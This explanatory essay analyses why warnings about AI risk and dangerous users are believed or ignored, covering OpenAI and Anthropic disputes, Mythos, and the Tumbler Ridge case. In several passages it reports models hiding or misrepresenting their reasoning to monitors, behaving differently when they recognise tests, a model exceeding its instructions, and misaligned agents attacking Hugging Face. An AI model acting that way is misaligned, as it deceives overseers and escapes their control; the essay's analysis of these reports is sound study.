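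In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States, whose codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. She distinguished signals, clues to what is going to happen, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading clues around them. In one intercepted message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. This was hard to recognize as a signal at the time because Japan was also asking about ships in other ports, and many other reports pointed to an attack on the Soviet Union or in South-East Asia. Even the warnings that American commanders received were ambiguous. The army's commander in Hawaii took one to be mainly about sabotage and had the aircraft parked close together so that they could be guarded, which made them easier to bomb.

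In terms of Bayes' rule, noise is a high false-alarm rate. Only 16 of the excitable team's 408 warnings were true, so executives face a small version of Wohlstetter's problem of picking out true signals from noise. An investigator who reads the 16 after a disaster, without the 392 false alarms around them, wonders why they were ignored.

The political scientist Richard Betts drew a bleaker conclusion in "Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" (1978). He starts from the claim that in the best-known failures, the leaders who received the information usually made the worst mistakes, rather than the people who gathered or analysed it. This may partly reflect the choice of cases, since a warning stopped before it reaches a leader leaves less of a record than one that a president ignored. Amy Zegart, in *Spying Blind* (2007), counted 23 occasions on which the CIA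 or the FBI might have disrupted the attacks of 11 September 2001, and mostly blamed the way the agencies were organised.

Betts argues that the evidence is nearly always ambiguous, so leaders must rely on what they already believe to interpret it. Leaders keep those beliefs because they are usually right, but the beliefs also lead them to dismiss the rare report that contradicts them. Ariel Levite objected in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) that the Americans lacked good evidence before Pearl Harbor. Six months after that attack, codebreakers worked out that Japan was about to attack Midway, and roughly when, and the navy's commanders believed them and won the battle. Levite's comparison suggests that better evidence can overcome prior beliefs, at least when it shows where and roughly when an attack will come.

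The last premise, that every remedy brings its own failures, is true, but those failures do not cancel out every gain. Assuming the worst is expensive and produces false alarms, which make people tired of warnings. Inviting more opinions lets a leader choose the agreeable one, and official dissent soon becomes a ritual that nobody listens to. Still, a second independent test improves the odds that a warning is right, and Betts accepted that modest improvements were possible.

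Betts concluded that some intelligence failures will always occur and that governments should prepare to survive them. This follows from his premises, but it doesn't establish how often failures must occur, and halving their number would be well worth the effort. AI companies have an advantage over intelligence services because they can test the same model repeatedly, whereas nobody can rerun an enemy's preparations for war. That advantage shrinks if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

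Preparing to survive failure is also poor advice when the first failure could be irreversible. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left in 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he criticises OpenAI for fixing problems only once they emerge. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, and it has merit because a company can learn from small failures which of its warnings to believe. Robinson counters that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, and that AI companies work with much less redundancy than the nuclear industry.

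### The e-mails to OpenAI's executives

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees wrote that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, including questions about the software OpenAI used to manage safety day to day, and that executives either dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly. Reporters at The New York Times saw the two employees' messages, and DT Next carried the newspaper's account in September 2026.

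The reason the executives reportedly gave concerned only C. A recipient who discounts a warning on rational grounds would dispute p or L, perhaps by arguing that the existing monitoring is better than the writer thinks or that an escaped model could do little damage. The executives also treated a request for better monitoring as if it were a request for delay. The two may have been inseparable, because engineers who are building monitoring tools cannot also be preparing a launch, but some monitoring could surely have been added while the tests ran.

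OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising safety issues. Pusateri said OpenAI had slowed some of its development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but conceded that it needed to move faster. None of this directly contradicts the account of the e-mails.

The account omits facts needed for a fair judgement. Nobody has published the e-mails in full, so outsiders cannot tell whether they gave a probability or described a particular harm. Outsiders also don't know how many other warnings the executives were weighing. If the executives received 50 warnings of similar strength in those months and two were about real threats, each had a 4% chance of being right, compared with 40% if they received only five. Reporters who look for ignored warnings after a disaster will find the ones that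 came true, and the employees who spoke to them had an interest in being remembered as right. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article acknowledges.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The article does not name the executives who answered the e-mails.

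### The reports from outside researchers

The same article describes two groups of outside security researchers who found OpenAI unwelcoming. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had broken into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. Stuckey wrote in a shared chat channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, said they felt OpenAI was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

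The Hacker News reports details that make OpenAI look better. The researchers had taken over several employees' accounts and reached an internal store of code, and by Hacktron's own account OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. The researchers had also gone through the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, which its bug bounty programme did not cover. Stuckey's irritation therefore had some basis, and it did not delay the fix. OpenAI fixed the flaw but may have discounted Pedhapati's wider complaint that a company building such powerful technology still had the security habits of a startup. An angry reply may also discourage the next researcher from reporting a flaw, even though this one was fixed quickly.

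The report from the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, fared worse at first. In September its researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that exposed a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised computer. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said that the report languished in the official programme until he contacted friends at OpenAI and Stuckey, all of whom responded well. The evidence was the same before and after he used these connections, so the delay is hard to defend as a considered judgement about p or L.

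It may still have been a small error. Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) notes that an attacker needed malware already on the victim's Mac, and that there were no confirmed victims. OpenAI listed the repair on 25 September, so the episode took less than four weeks. Wardle called the flaw trivially easy to exploit and thought the $500 reward was low for its severity. A busy triage team could reasonably have put the report behind more urgent ones, though somebody should then have told Wardle. Pusateri's statement that OpenAI took immediate action on researchers' findings fits Hacktron's case much better than this one.

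### Researchers and executives in November 2026

By the autumn, the disagreement inside the leading companies was about much more than monitoring. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

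The researchers argue partly that tests are becoming less informative. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* adds that Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September that models increasingly know when someone is watching them. This makes a clean result weaker evidence that a model is safe. If the careful team in the earlier example finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 2% to about 0.5%. If models that recognise the test cut the team's hit rate from 80% to 40%, the chance falls only to 1.3%. An executive with a threshold of 1% would be right to release the first model and wrong to release the second, but might not notice the difference because neither report would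 contain a warning.

The companies answered that they were already making sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Executives also see benefits that a safety researcher has no duty to weigh. The New Voice of Ukraine lists medical breakthroughs and faster science among their reasons for continuing, along with the fear that China would overtake American companies. After Anthropic's stock-market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough of safety and human control.

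IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees are unnamed and that no executive responds to the specific charge about profits. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Still, some leaders voice much the same worry in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling it absurd to race forward at all costs once you understand the stakes. It describes leaders who fear falling behind if they slow down and losing control if they don't.

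Leaders like these may accept the researchers' estimate of p and still decline to act, because L includes only the loss that acting would avert. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway. Holding back then averts only a quarter of the $1 billion loss on average, so the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, and the careful team's 14% warning no longer justifies a delay. But every rival can make the same calculation, so they all go ahead despite a warning that would have stopped any one of them if it had no rivals. This is a reasonable argument for asking governments to limit every company, but not for neglecting to monitor one's own tests, because a company that stops its own model from breaking out averts that harm whatever its rivals do.

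Companies can also reach different decisions without anyone ignoring a warning. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. Anthropic had just said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its report. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, a safer model or more confidence than it should have had. Outsiders could not tell which, and the employees who could had the same evidence as the executives they disagreed with.

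## Why governments and the public doubt warnings from AI companies

When an AI company warns that its own model is dangerous, governments and the public usually can't examine the model. They have to judge the company instead, and it may gain from being believed. In a September 2026 post, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, conceded to Anthropic and OpenAI, "I don't see what you see in the lab." He then told them to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies* quotes the post.

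### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the recipient can't check it. A warning from an AI company is informative only to the extent that the company would have kept quiet about a safe model. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous. If a company would call its model dangerous whether or not it is, a government that hears the warning should still put the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. If the company warned about every dangerous model and half of the safe ones, that chance would rise to a third.

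Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). In an AI version of their standard example, the level of danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the company knows it. The government wants its level of caution to match the danger. The company wants 10 points more caution, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals. The company can't credibly report an exact number, because the government knows it would be tempted to exaggerate.

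The company can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. The government responds to "below 30" with a caution of 15 and to "above 30" with 65, the middle of each range. If the danger is exactly 30, the company would like a caution of 40, which is equally far from both responses. At any other level of danger, it does better by telling the truth. If it wanted 25 or more extra points of caution, nothing it said would be credible.

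In this example the company gains from alarm, so its reassuring message is more precise. A company that gains from seeming safe has the opposite bias, so its warnings deserve more trust than its reassurances. AI companies plausibly have both motives, and much of the argument in 2026 was about which was stronger.

### Costly signals

A warning is easier to believe when the sender also does something that would be foolish if the warning were false. Economists call this a costly signal. It must be a worse deal for a bluffing sender than for an honest one. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a company deciding whether to withhold a model.

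| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost | −500 | −500 |
| Expected damages avoided | +800 | 0 |
| Gain from looking responsible | +300 | +300 |
| Net result of withholding | +600 | −200 |

Only the company with the dangerous model gains by withholding it, so withholding is convincing evidence of danger. But if looking responsible were worth $600 million, perhaps because the company was about to sell shares, a company with a safe model would also gain $100 million by withholding it. Withholding would then be no better evidence of danger than a verbal warning. Outsiders can estimate the lost sales, but they have to guess the figures in the other two rows.

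Resigning or giving up pay is good evidence that an employee is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right, since sincere people can be mistaken and some people gain fame or a better job by resigning publicly. Colleagues' decisions to stay aren't much evidence of safety either, because those colleagues have salaries and shares to lose.

### The sceptic's argument

Sceptics argue that AI companies' warnings advertise a product's power, that they invite rules that burden rivals, and that similar warnings have been wrong before. They conclude that governments should disregard the warnings.

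The theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising is partly right, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds like one worth having. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is poor evidence for or against the theory, because American companies selling shares must disclose serious risks, and their lawyers tend to list anything that could lead to a lawsuit. Warnings can also hurt share prices. Stocks slipped after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The advertising theory fits warnings about a model's abilities much better than warnings about disobedience, because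 few customers want a model that ignores instructions.

The suspicion about rivals is a fear of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel, and of wanting an approval process that would override product liability. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said that the companies were really asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' pleas for regulation to a Trojan horse, according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*.

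Amodei (2026) gave sceptics some support when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A slowdown that binds every developer does tend to keep the leaders ahead. But his later proposals contradict Huang's charge. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei saying that new rules should not weaken existing liability, that complying with them should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to go further.

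Proposing rules also commits a company to little, so its lobbying is better evidence of what it wants. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits. Those efforts count against the capture theory, since a company that wanted audits to burden its rivals would be unlikely to oppose them. They also make OpenAI's public support for oversight look less sincere. In any case, a rule can favour large companies and still be necessary. Drug approval favours large drugmakers, but it is needed because some drugs are poisonous.

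The usual example of an earlier mistaken warning is GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had called the delay hype. OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision, and holding back a research model for nine months did little harm. Still, no great wave of abuse followed the full release, so sceptics can fairly say the fear was at least exaggerated. In 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman also said he had been wrong to expect AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*.

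Amodei's record is more mixed than the sceptics suggest. He writes that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. If he held that view at the time, his support for a slowdown depends on the evidence, so his call for one in 2026 is some indication of the risk.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the danger is a hoax. A warning that carries no information should leave the government's estimate of the danger unchanged, and that estimate need not be near zero. To call the danger a hoax, the government needs separate evidence that the models are safe. By September 2026 there was evidence of danger that did not depend on any developer's word, because Hugging Face had itself reported the attack on its systems.

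### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could fix flaws first. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but that was ambiguous evidence of sincerity, because the restriction also made the model famous and a company short of computing power might limit access to a new model anyway.

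The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos within days. It was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test did not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company. AISLE, a security firm with AI products of its own, found that much smaller, freely available models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. However, AISLE had shown those models the relevant pieces of code, and finding that code is a large part of the work.

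Anthropic's claim about the model's ability therefore held up fairly well, though the gap between Mythos and other models was smaller than the publicity implied. Anews' *I am the hoax buster* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, singled out Mythos in September for its advanced hacking capabilities. Chen had no reason to help Anthropic's marketing, although security ministers have their own reasons to stress foreign threats. A government could test this warning, unlike most others in 2026, so officials no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word.

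### Jacob Coxon and other insiders

Coxon, the researcher who said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a public panic that led to strict limits on AI would probably make those worth less.

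That is strong evidence that he was sincere. He did gain attention, as his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*), but he could hardly have counted on that. His resignation is much weaker evidence about any particular model. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later, and that models which recognise tests were becoming harder to monitor.

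In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*, Sacks says it makes no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thinks the technology will end humanity. Coxon had already answered a similar objection in his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. Coxon considers this an arrogant gamble, but it is a coherent reason to build something you fear. He added that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and voice their fears in private. If so, the public warnings understate these leaders' fears rather than exaggerate them.

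Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger stayed at the company, so he sacrificed less, but he risked annoying his employer and gave a number that others can dispute. Reuters has also reported on testimonies published at frominside.ai. Such statements are more informative when people sign them, particularly people whose non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticize an employer. Testimonies from people who work together and read the same posts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

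### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

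In a post quoted at length in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, Sacks replied by telling the two companies to go ahead and slow down by themselves. If they refused, he wrote, everyone would know that the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". Asking the companies to show their sincerity by giving something up was sensible, but this test could not separate honest companies from scheming ones. An honest company might refuse to slow down alone because it expected a less careful rival to take its place. And if the companies did slow down, Sacks could have attributed it to ordinary commercial motives, since he said in the same post that holding back would simply be good business after the Hugging Face attack.

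Two weeks later OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. This was only one model, and OpenAI may have had a commercial motive, since customers might have disliked the model's habit of exceeding its instructions, but the defect was still real. Anthropic's record is also mixed. Amodei wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that evaluators had begun work and that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices but says that it sometimes doesn't, and he complains that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access it promised. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

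A unilateral pause would be a signal that required far greater sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for one partly because it would "signal seriousness to China" before negotiations. Chinese observers doubted Amodei's less demanding plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Meanwhile, American officials were saying that a slowdown would give China the lead.

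### Trump, Sacks and Huang

President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax in a series of posts on 14 September. He argued that a slowdown would help China, that the government already had strong criminal and regulatory powers over the companies, and that AI would bring enormous economic growth. He also asked, as grounds for suspicion, when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But if the rules really would bankrupt the companies, asking for them is a reason to believe the warning. Trump's objection also conflicts with Vance's suspicion that the rules would secretly enrich the companies, because the same rules can't do both.

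Trump's actions were less dismissive than his posts. He had signed an executive order on AI in June, and his government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's most advanced models. On 29 September he and six companies announced a one-page accord that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it was voluntary. The companies gave up little by signing it, so it is weak evidence that either side had changed its mind.

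Sacks's view was more moderate than Trump's. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that caution was warranted and the risks were manageable, but that the fear was "becoming a panic" and that political actors had an incentive to amplify it before an election. He wanted the companies to make their products safe or step aside for someone who could. His point about elections is reasonable, but it also applies to politicians who play down the danger. Sacks has invested in SpaceX and Facebook, whose businesses now include AI models.

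Huang accepted that safety concerns were legitimate but objected to predictions of extinction by 2030, calling them unscientific "doomsday narratives". He put the chance of the world ending by then at 0%. No test of a model could justify that figure, and even a 1% chance would matter enormously. His estimate also doesn't directly contradict Hubinger's, which covers a longer period. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, Huang was asked why Americans should trust him, and told CBS News that Nvidia's success depends on the safe use of AI. That is true, but Nvidia is worth $5.3 trillion because companies keep buying chips to build larger models. Financial interest is therefore at least as good a reason to discount Huang as it is to discount Amodei.

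Huang and Sacks's best shared argument is that companies already have to pay for the damage their products do. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union is about to strengthen this pressure by treating software as a product under strict liability, so victims need not prove negligence. Liability works well for ordinary harms, but courts can do nothing about extinction. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits gives it little more reason to prevent a disaster costing ten times its value than one costing exactly its value.

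### When warnings persuade

In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto studied a similar problem in foreign policy, asking why governments and international organisations believe some warnings of violent conflict and ignore others. Their cases included Rwanda in 1994 and Ukraine in 2014. They give more weight to the relationship between the source and the recipient, the political context and the nature of the conflict than to the usual explanation that leaders lack the will to listen, which they think is too simple.

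Amodei's call met few of these conditions in Washington. Anthropic's relations with the government were bad, since the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. The timing was worse. Midterm elections were two months away, and Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president saw the AI boom as his own. The threat was also unfamiliar, although the Hugging Face attack gave Amodei a recent example. Altman had a better relationship with Trump and had met him the week before, but his support for Amodei's plan did not stop the posts about a hoax. Coxon had no relationship with the government and addressed the public instead. The Mythos warning met the conditions best in Britain, where ministers could hear about the model from their own institute.

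Distrust of the companies also led some people to believe the warnings. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, took the warnings as an admission that the industry had lied about the dangers from the beginning, and planned a joint event with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

The comparison with foreign policy is limited because the diplomats, analysts and journalists who warn of wars don't usually profit from selling weapons. An AI company that warns about its own product is trusted less because it has a financial interest, which a better relationship with the president would not remove. Huang has the president's trust and a financial interest in playing down the danger, so a warning from him would probably carry more weight in the White House than one from Amodei.

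## Warnings that a user intends violence or other harm

AI companies sometimes discover that a user may be planning to hurt somebody. A company gains little by reporting its own customer, which gives governments less reason to suspect the motives behind this kind of warning but also means the company may never send it.

Software scans conversations for signs of violence, and human reviewers read the ones it flags. The reviewers can ban the account, and they or their superiors can refer the case to the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might contact the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Out of respect for users' privacy, it did not refer those who threatened only themselves.

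A company can spend weeks testing a model it suspects is dangerous, but a user who intends violence may be only days from acting. A warning about a user also concerns a particular person, who has a right to privacy and may not have committed any crime. The company depends on the police to deal with the user in person. Banning the account may make things worse, because the company then stops seeing what the user writes.

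### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

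Accounts differ on who made that decision, even among outlets summarising the same Journal report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), leaders overruled employees who wanted to make a referral. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes that the dozen employees themselves decided against a referral.

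*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a more serious allegation, made later by people who were at the school during the shooting. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. One complaint blames that team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, and says Sam Altman approved the decision. It makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but may not yet have proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it absolutely false that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. He said the investigators and lawyers report to him. His published reply leaves open whether the investigators recommended telling the RCMP.

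Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the police named her as the killer. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on her chat history, reports that she kept discussing guns and mass shootings with ChatGPT until February 2026. On 10 February she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

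OpenAI staff met a representative of the British Columbia government the next day. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the premier's office said the two sides had already scheduled the meeting to discuss opening an office in Canada. Global News does not report that anyone mentioned the account. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting, but the public learned of the ban from the Journal ten days after the attack.

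After federal ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, O'Leary wrote in a letter of 26 February that the company had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company would not tell Global News when it made the change. If it did so in the autumn of 2025, it could have checked old cases against the new criteria before the shooting. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for such a check in March and wanted it to cover every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

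In a letter dated 23 April, Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. The letter did not mention that some employees had wanted to do so. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

Eby also said the attack could have been prevented, which nobody can know. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. A referral might have prompted them to act again or led to another visit that changed nothing.

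The case exposes a weakness in OpenAI's test. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the leaders may well have been right in June that it was not imminent. But imminence is more useful for deciding how fast the police should act than for deciding whether to tell them about someone. O'Leary's letter still describes the aim as catching a potential risk of "imminent violence", so reviewers could interpret the looser criteria strictly and miss a similar case.

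### How often a referral would be right

Future attackers are so rare that even careful reviewers will mostly refer harmless people. Suppose, for illustration, that software flags 10,000 accounts and 5 of them belong to future attackers. Reviewers refer 80% of the attackers, which is 4 people, and 2% of everyone else, which is about 200. Only 4 of the 204 referrals, or 1 in 51, are of future attackers. The table compares this with a stricter and a looser rule, also with invented figures.

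| Rule | Attackers referred | Others referred | Referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (40% of attackers, 0.1% of others) | 2 | 10 | 1 in 6 |
| Middle (80% and 2%) | 4 | 200 | 1 in 51 |
| Loose (100% and 20%) | 5 | 1,999 | 1 in 401 |

A company that moves from the strict rule to the middle one catches two more attackers and wrongly reports 190 more people, or 95 for each extra attacker. If it then moves to the loose rule, it catches the last attacker but wrongly reports about 1,800 more people. A company could therefore reasonably adopt the middle rule and stop there.

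There is a good case for accepting a rate of 1 in 51. If the police stopped a quarter of the attackers they heard about, the middle rule would prevent one attack for every 200 people wrongly reported. Police visits can go badly, especially when armed officers meet someone in a mental health crisis. But even if one wrong report in 1,000 led to a death, 200 wrong reports would cause 0.2 deaths on average, while the attack in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people.

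Reporting users to the police can also do harm, though this harm is harder to count. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown recalls parents who got into trouble after automated systems flagged photos of their children in the bath, and innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. A wrong report could likewise cause someone trouble for years. Other users might stop telling a chatbot about their violent thoughts, including some users it would have steered towards help. Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police.

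Whether the rate is acceptable depends largely on what the police do with a referral. A 1-in-51 chance easily justifies a confidential check of police records, but not forced entry into a home. The records check would also make the next step more accurate. Suppose the police had once removed guns from 40% of the attackers referred to them and from 2% of the others. Among the 204 people referred, about 1.6 attackers and 4 others would have such a record, so a match would raise the chance of a real threat from 2% to about 29%. In Van Rootselaar's case, OpenAI had the conversations and the police had the history with firearms, but neither had both pieces of information.

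These results depend on the assumed numbers. If only one flagged account in 10,000 belonged to a future attacker, about 1 in 250 referrals under the middle rule would be right. The companies may not know the true figure, because they can't easily find out what unreported users went on to do.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

American courts faced a similar problem with psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then told staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

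Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court ruled that if a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

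The Tumbler Ridge case resembles Tarasoff because OpenAI learned of possible violence from private conversations and did not pass it on. Survivors and the province have sued OpenAI in California, so judges there may have to decide how far Tarasoff's reasoning extends. But the Tarasoff court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions. OpenAI's reviewers read messages from a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users, and have to work out whether the messages describe a plan, a fantasy or a story.

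California has also limited the duty to cases with an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood if the county released him, and after his release he did. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened anyone in particular. If Van Rootselaar's messages of June 2025 identified no victim, even a therapist who heard the same things might have had no duty to warn anyone. A duty meant to prevent school shootings would need to cover threats against a group or a place.

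Requiring therapists to warn may also have backfired. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states and estimated that these laws raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The evidence is only suggestive, because comparisons between states can't easily rule out other causes. Chatbot users might also become more guarded, but less would be lost because a chatbot does not offer treatment. According to Mother Jones, eight months of conversation did nothing to restrain Van Rootselaar.

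### What governments have required and proposed

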